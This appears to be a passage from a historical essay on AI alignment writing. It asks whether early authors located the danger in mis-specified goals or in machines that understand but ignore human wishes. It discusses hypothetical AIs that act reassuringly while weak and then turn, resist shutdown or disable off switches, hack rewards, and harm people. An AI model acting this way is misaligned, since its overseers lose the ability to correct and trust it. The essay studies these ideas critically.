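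The abstract assumes that people fully control the agent's preferences, and the remaining question is what they would write. Making the agent care is therefore not the difficulty here, which confirms that the gap Bensinger described is at least partly the difficulty of stating goals.

Later in the talk, Yudkowsky tells a fable to explain why he expects alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it does so by improving the lives of people nearby. When it gets smarter, it wants to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It gets smarter again and wants to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. It realises that the programmers would disapprove, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. It then becomes much smarter and builds nanotechnology.

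The programmers have again given the AI the wrong goal. But the AI in the fable understands what would upset them before it is powerful enough to ignore them, so Yudkowsky was not assuming in 2016 that all such understanding arrives with superintelligence. He doesn't consider whether the programmers could have asked the AI, at the heroin stage, what was wrong with rewarding smiles.

In a research proposal about advanced machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) sorted MIRI's work into two kinds. One would make it easier to specify intended goals as objective functions, and the other would avoid large side effects and bad incentives even if the function was slightly wrong. Both respond to the difficulty of getting the function right. In his October 2016 talk at New York University, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky asked what could be hard about "pointing" an AI at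 the values people intuitively have in mind. The abstract leaves unclear whether pointing means choosing the target or making the AI aim at it.

### Two jobs in one diagram

Soares retold the cauldron story in a talk at Google. The published version, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017), separates the two problems more clearly than anything else MIRI produced in these years. It uses V for what people actually value and U for the goal the AI ends up with. Soares says the critical work is mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure the part of the AI that chooses actions is correctly "hooked up" to the resulting U, so someone could succeed at either job and fail at the other.

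Soares returns to birth control to show why hooking up is hard, whereas in 2014 he and Fallenstein had used it to make a point about understanding. In the talk, natural selection selects very strictly for one simple thing, genetic fitness, and still produces people who want love, justice and good food. Even with a clear target, the process gives the resulting mind different goals. The same failure occurs on the hospital's training wards, where the programmers reward good nursing and the machine comes to pursue quiet. By 2017, Soares was describing a problem of motivation that would remain even if specification were solved.

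He also says that the most important part of alignment is being able to "crack open the hood" and check whether the goals inside the system match the ones its makers were selecting for. This is good evidence for Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's account of what MIRI cared about most, at least from 2017.

But Soares did not treat the choice of goal as easy. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he imagines a box that takes a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes its output extremely large. The box does exactly what you ask, so nobody has to make it pursue the goal. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reposted in April 2017, Soares says he would know how to cause a random catastrophe with the box, but not how to do any good in the real world. In MIRI's own copy, he says more mildly that he doesn't know how to use it to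 develop a new technology without causing catastrophes, and a note concedes that people could use it to mine bitcoin or prove theorems. MIRI probably revised its copy after the repost. In both versions the difficulty is what to put into the box, which is what Barnett said MIRI had claimed.

In a long note to the talk, Soares addresses the common idea that a vague instruction in English would be enough, because an AI more intelligent than us would probably understand English. He says this confuses the AI's model of the world with its objective function. The AI may learn a great deal about human language and concepts and use that knowledge to pursue its goal, but none of it will automatically "leak out" into the goal. Soares also makes the argument that Bensinger put to Barnett in 2023, that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong goals.

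Soares then gives three reasons why "do what I mean" is hard to build. Nobody knows how to state the idea precisely in code. An AI might do what people mean only because it is useful for some other goal, and stop when it finds a better way to reach that goal. And an AI trained to value doing what people mean might end up with a goal that matches this in training but differs disastrously in other situations. Only the first problem is about stating the goal. It is also the only one that could become much easier if a model can explain what people mean.

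## What other writers told researchers and the public

Before 2020, most people who heard that AI might be dangerous heard it from a computer science professor or a magazine column rather than from MIRI, often with the sorcerer's apprentice as the example. Nearly all of these writers described a machine with the wrong goal, but few said whether the machine would know that its goal was wrong.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

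The comparison between machines and wishes is much older than MIRI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture on automation in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a father who wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

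Wiener wrote that such tales assume "the agencies of magic are literal-minded", and he gave two examples of machines that behave the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by filling his warehouse with bottles he can't sell. A machine that has learned strategy from war games wins on points and destroys the country it is fighting for, because the rules for victory don't match what the country wanted.

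Wiener's explanation of why these things go wrong is a claim about specification, although "literal-minded" sounds like a comment on how well the machine understands people. He writes that people and machines are foreign to each other and that communication between them about their common purpose may be incomplete. Either the speaker or the listener could be at fault for that, but in his next sentence he puts the responsibility on the speaker, warning people to make certain that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire".

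Norbert Wiener's best example of a learning machine was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Nobody would ask whether that program knew what its programmer really wanted, and Wiener wasn't comparing the machine he warned about with one that understood more. He worried more about speed. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. The operator could switch the machine off, but he might not find out in time that he should.

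Wiener came closest to discussing an AI's motivation in a passage about slavery. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master instead of obeying him. That slave presumably knew exactly what his master wanted. But Wiener didn't connect this example to the story of the monkey's paw, and the article never describes a machine that knows the father wants his son alive and kills the son anyway.

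Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that we should expect learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that exterminated its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. This is again a problem of how the goal is specified. He added that the machine "will not pay the slightest attention" to anything else, which could describe a machine that knows nothing beyond its goal or one that knows more but has no reason to act on it.

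In a later chapter, Wiener did say that computers understand less than people. He thought the brain's chief advantage was its ability to handle "vague ideas, as yet imperfectly defined", which the computers of the day could hardly do. He was describing existing computers and arguing for dividing work between people and machines, so the passage isn't evidence that he expected all future machines to have the same weakness.

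His example was machine translation. He doubted that linguists would be able to write rules defining a good translation in the foreseeable future, so he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils, until it had learned enough to work mostly by itself. The expert could recognise a good translation without having to define one. This 1964 proposal avoided the specification problem, and it resembles the later practice of training language models on people's ratings of their answers.

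### A robot obsessed with chess

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, did not discuss wishes when he presented his paper "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He approved the transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) after someone revised it for clarity, so it may not give his exact words.

Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would behave in certain ways, whatever its goal and the technology used to build it. His example was a robot built to play chess, which he said would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it could play no more chess. It would also break into other people's machines, because more computers would help it play.

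His most relevant statement is that a system gathering resources does "not particularly a priori care about who you hurt". This is a claim about motivation. He doesn't say whether the robot understands what its owners wanted, though the word "sociopath" suggests that it might, since we usually imagine a sociopath as someone who understands people well enough to use them.

Omohundro also said that an AI would want to "clarify what its goals actually are". He reasoned that it would expect later versions of itself to make changes, and would want those changes to serve its current goals. If its programmers had buried a goal somewhere in a complicated algorithm, the AI would work out what the algorithm actually aimed at, rather than what the programmers had in mind. Bensinger made much the same argument about the seed AI five years later.

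Omohundro's talk makes it sound fairly easy to specify a goal. If a chess robot's goal is to increase the number in the register that counts its wins, it can change the number without playing. His solution was to write the goal in terms of what you want to happen in the world. That may work for chess, where everyone agrees on what a win is, but it helps much less with writing a goal for a hospital ward.

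In December 2018, a blogger at Utrecht University found Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives" through a Vox article, which the blogger considered well written but misguided. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) summarises the danger as a system whose goals always justify the means. This is only one reader, and a hostile one, but the summary doesn't mention a machine misunderstanding anyone, and Omohundro's paper doesn't describe a machine misreading a wish.

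### A spam filter that knows better

*AI risk*, a short summary on LessWrong, states the distinction most plainly for newcomers. It probably dates from the spring of 2014, a few months before Bostrom's book, because a commenter mentions having just seen that season's Captain America film. Its example is a spam filter that becomes extremely powerful and reduces spam by having all the spammers killed, or everyone.

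*AI risk* accepts that the filter "may have a perfect understanding", eventually, that its programmers didn't want it to kill everyone. It argues that this isn't enough, because the filter's goal is only what they actually programmed, and it has no motivation to follow the spirit of their instruction. The author also thought that such an AI would hide its intentions while it was weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

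Even so, the paragraph before that one warns against expecting an AI "to interpret things the way we would", and the list of main points at the top predicts that an intelligent AI would probably not interpret ambiguous goals safely. Someone who stopped after the list would think the danger was misinterpretation. The summary also calls for programmers to put every unstated limit on a goal into code, which is a demand about specification. Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, a short 2014 MIRI book for general readers, likewise emphasises how precisely people would have to state what they value.

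One commenter described telling a partner, who had never encountered the idea, that an AI might try to kill us without being evil. The partner answered, "maybe it decides killing us will solve some other problem it has," and so explained the danger without suggesting that the AI had misunderstood anything. The commenters then argued at length about whether people could ever understand a superintelligence's goals, and one compared us to chimpanzees.

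### Russell and the forgotten variable

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, had much more influence on other researchers. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment published by Edge that November, compared AI to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. In all three stories, Russell wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced the passage on its website, and Soares quoted from the comment in his Google talk before introducing the cauldron example.

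Russell gave a mathematical reason for expecting this. If a system can change *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

Suppose the machine on the hospital ward controls how many hours a day the patients are awake, and each waking hour adds 2.5 points to the ward's total pain score. The machine's only goal is to minimize pain, so it reduces waking hours to zero. The programmers notice the missing variable and add a reward of 3 points per waking hour. The machine now gains half a point for each waking hour, so it keeps the patients awake for all 24. Including a variable is therefore not enough if its weight is slightly wrong.

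This claim is about specification. In the passage that FHI quotes, Russell assumes that a human designer specifies the utility function, and says that human values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". He doesn't discuss what the machine knows about people, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The machine on the ward would choose the same number of hours however much it knew about patients. A researcher can see this from the mathematics, but someone who remembers only the genie can't tell whether the argument depends on what the machine knows.

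He added that researchers would have to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that work among people. Such systems might well not know what people want, and he didn't distinguish that difficulty from the first one.

In a set of slides for researchers, Russell quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine next to King Midas, under the heading "Value misalignment". The slide leaves out the middle of the sentence, where Wiener explains that people can't intervene because the machine acts too fast for them to have the information they need. On the next slide, Russell gives a reason closer to Omohundro's, that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine stays in existence and acquires more resources, so the machine has a reason to resist its owner. Anyone who knew Wiener only from the slide could easily think he had made this argument about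 resistance in 1960, which he had not.

### Apples and oranges

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, addressed people who build machine learning systems. Its main example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The researchers ask whether programmers can prevent this "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb", which is again a question about specification. Another robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. Both examples work whether or not the robot understands what its owner wants.

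Paul Christiano, who was one of the six, made the distinction much more sharply in his own posts. In "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" (2015), he supposed that an algorithm had unlimited data about how a person behaves. Such an algorithm might predict everything a nurse will do, including the wrong dose she gives at the end of a double shift. It must also know that the dose was a mistake to work out what she wants, and Christiano argued that nobody knew how to separate people's mistakes from their preferences in general. His argument is mostly about specification, but it is also a reason to be careful with the word "understand", because a machine can predict people perfectly without anyone being able to infer what they want from its predictions.

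In "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018), Christiano called an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is still aligned even if H prefers oranges. By this definition, a crude machine that sedates a hospital ward because it thinks the nurses want silence is aligned, while a machine that knows they would be horrified and does it anyway is not. Christiano explicitly separated motivation from understanding and accepted that an AI with good motives might misunderstand people. A researcher could have learned this distinction from the post without reading anything by MIRI or Bostrom.

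### The machine that is sure of its goal

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the subject to a general audience. He thought it was a mistake to write human values into a machine, because they are so hard to get exactly right. He argued that a machine that takes its goal as certain will ignore people screaming at it to stop before it destroys the world, "because those are just words". Quotations from the book come from page proofs dated August 2019, so the printed wording may differ slightly.

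Russell's description of a machine that "assumes it knows the true objective perfectly" could support either claim. If the true objective is whatever people want, the machine has a false belief about people and is far too confident in it, much like the infallible machine that Loosemore thought could not be superintelligent. If the objective is the goal its programmers gave it, the machine can understand the screaming perfectly well and still disregard it. Russell adds that people's actions no longer matter to a machine that "knows the goal and pursues it", which fits the second reading better, though a general reader could easily take the first.

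Russell proposed a form of value learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. He argued that such a machine would let people switch it off while it was still unsure of their preferences. Suppose such a machine on a hospital ward is considering a new drug. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that the nurses would approve, which would earn it 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that they would be appalled, which would lose it 50. If it disables its off switch and gives the drug, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone, the nurses can stop it in the bad case, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

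If the machine becomes certain that the nurses want the drug, both options are worth 10 points, so the switch has no value to it. The machine accepts correction because it doesn't yet know something about people. Better understanding removes that reason, which does no harm if what the machine has learned is true.

Russell was optimistic about how much machines could learn about human preferences. He pointed to books, films and broadcasts as sources, and even to Sumerian records of people trading copper for barley. He wrote that an alien looking round our empty houses could begin to work out what we like from the carpets on the floors and the vases placed well away from table edges. He also thought that a machine watching a corrupt official take bribes to pay for his children's schooling would learn that the man wants his children educated, and would not learn to take bribes. He doesn't say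 in these passages how early a machine could learn such things.

The same chapter contains Russell's best-known example of a machine that does fail to understand. A domestic robot has to feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty and notices the cat. It cooks the cat because it "understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value". This robot lacks early understanding, and a better one would know how the family felt about the cat. Russell uses the story to illustrate an embarrassing product failure rather than the end of the world. He argues that companies have a commercial reason to make their robots safe, since one such incident could put the whole industry out of business.

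### Genies in the press

In his November 2012 *New Yorker* article about driverless cars and machine ethics, Gary Marcus wrote that almost any easy solution leads to a genie that gives us "what we've asked for, rather than what we truly desire". Wiener had written something similar in 1964, and Russell would do so in 2014. All three were making a claim about specification, but their wording describes a request to a listener. A listener who supplies exactly what the words say and ignores their obvious meaning seems not to have understood, and none of the three phrases makes clear that an AI's utility function has no listener.

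Marcus had a better example in the same passage, a car that never leaves the driveway because it is programmed to minimise harm. The example is much less vivid than a genie or a dopamine drip, but the fault is plainly in the rule rather than in how the car understood its owner.

Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015) is more accurate than its jokes suggest. It reports a lecture in which Russell placed the difficulty in "figuring out how to pose those problems", so a reader would learn that the difficulty lies with people. It then gives the examples of the sorcerer's apprentice and a third wish that undoes the first two. Like Marcus's article, it explains the problem of specification well but gives the reader no reason to think that the machine might know what people meant.

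The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, told the story of the cat in an undated article about King Midas, saying that the robot "doesn't understand that the sentimental value of the cat exceeds its nutritional value". Under the next heading, the article quotes Russell on a robot that has an objective and "pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". The article presents the two robots as examples of the same problem. A reader could reasonably combine them into a single machine that is intelligent enough to destroy humanity but doesn't understand why people value their cats. Hibbard and Loosemore called such a machine a contradiction, and the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea.
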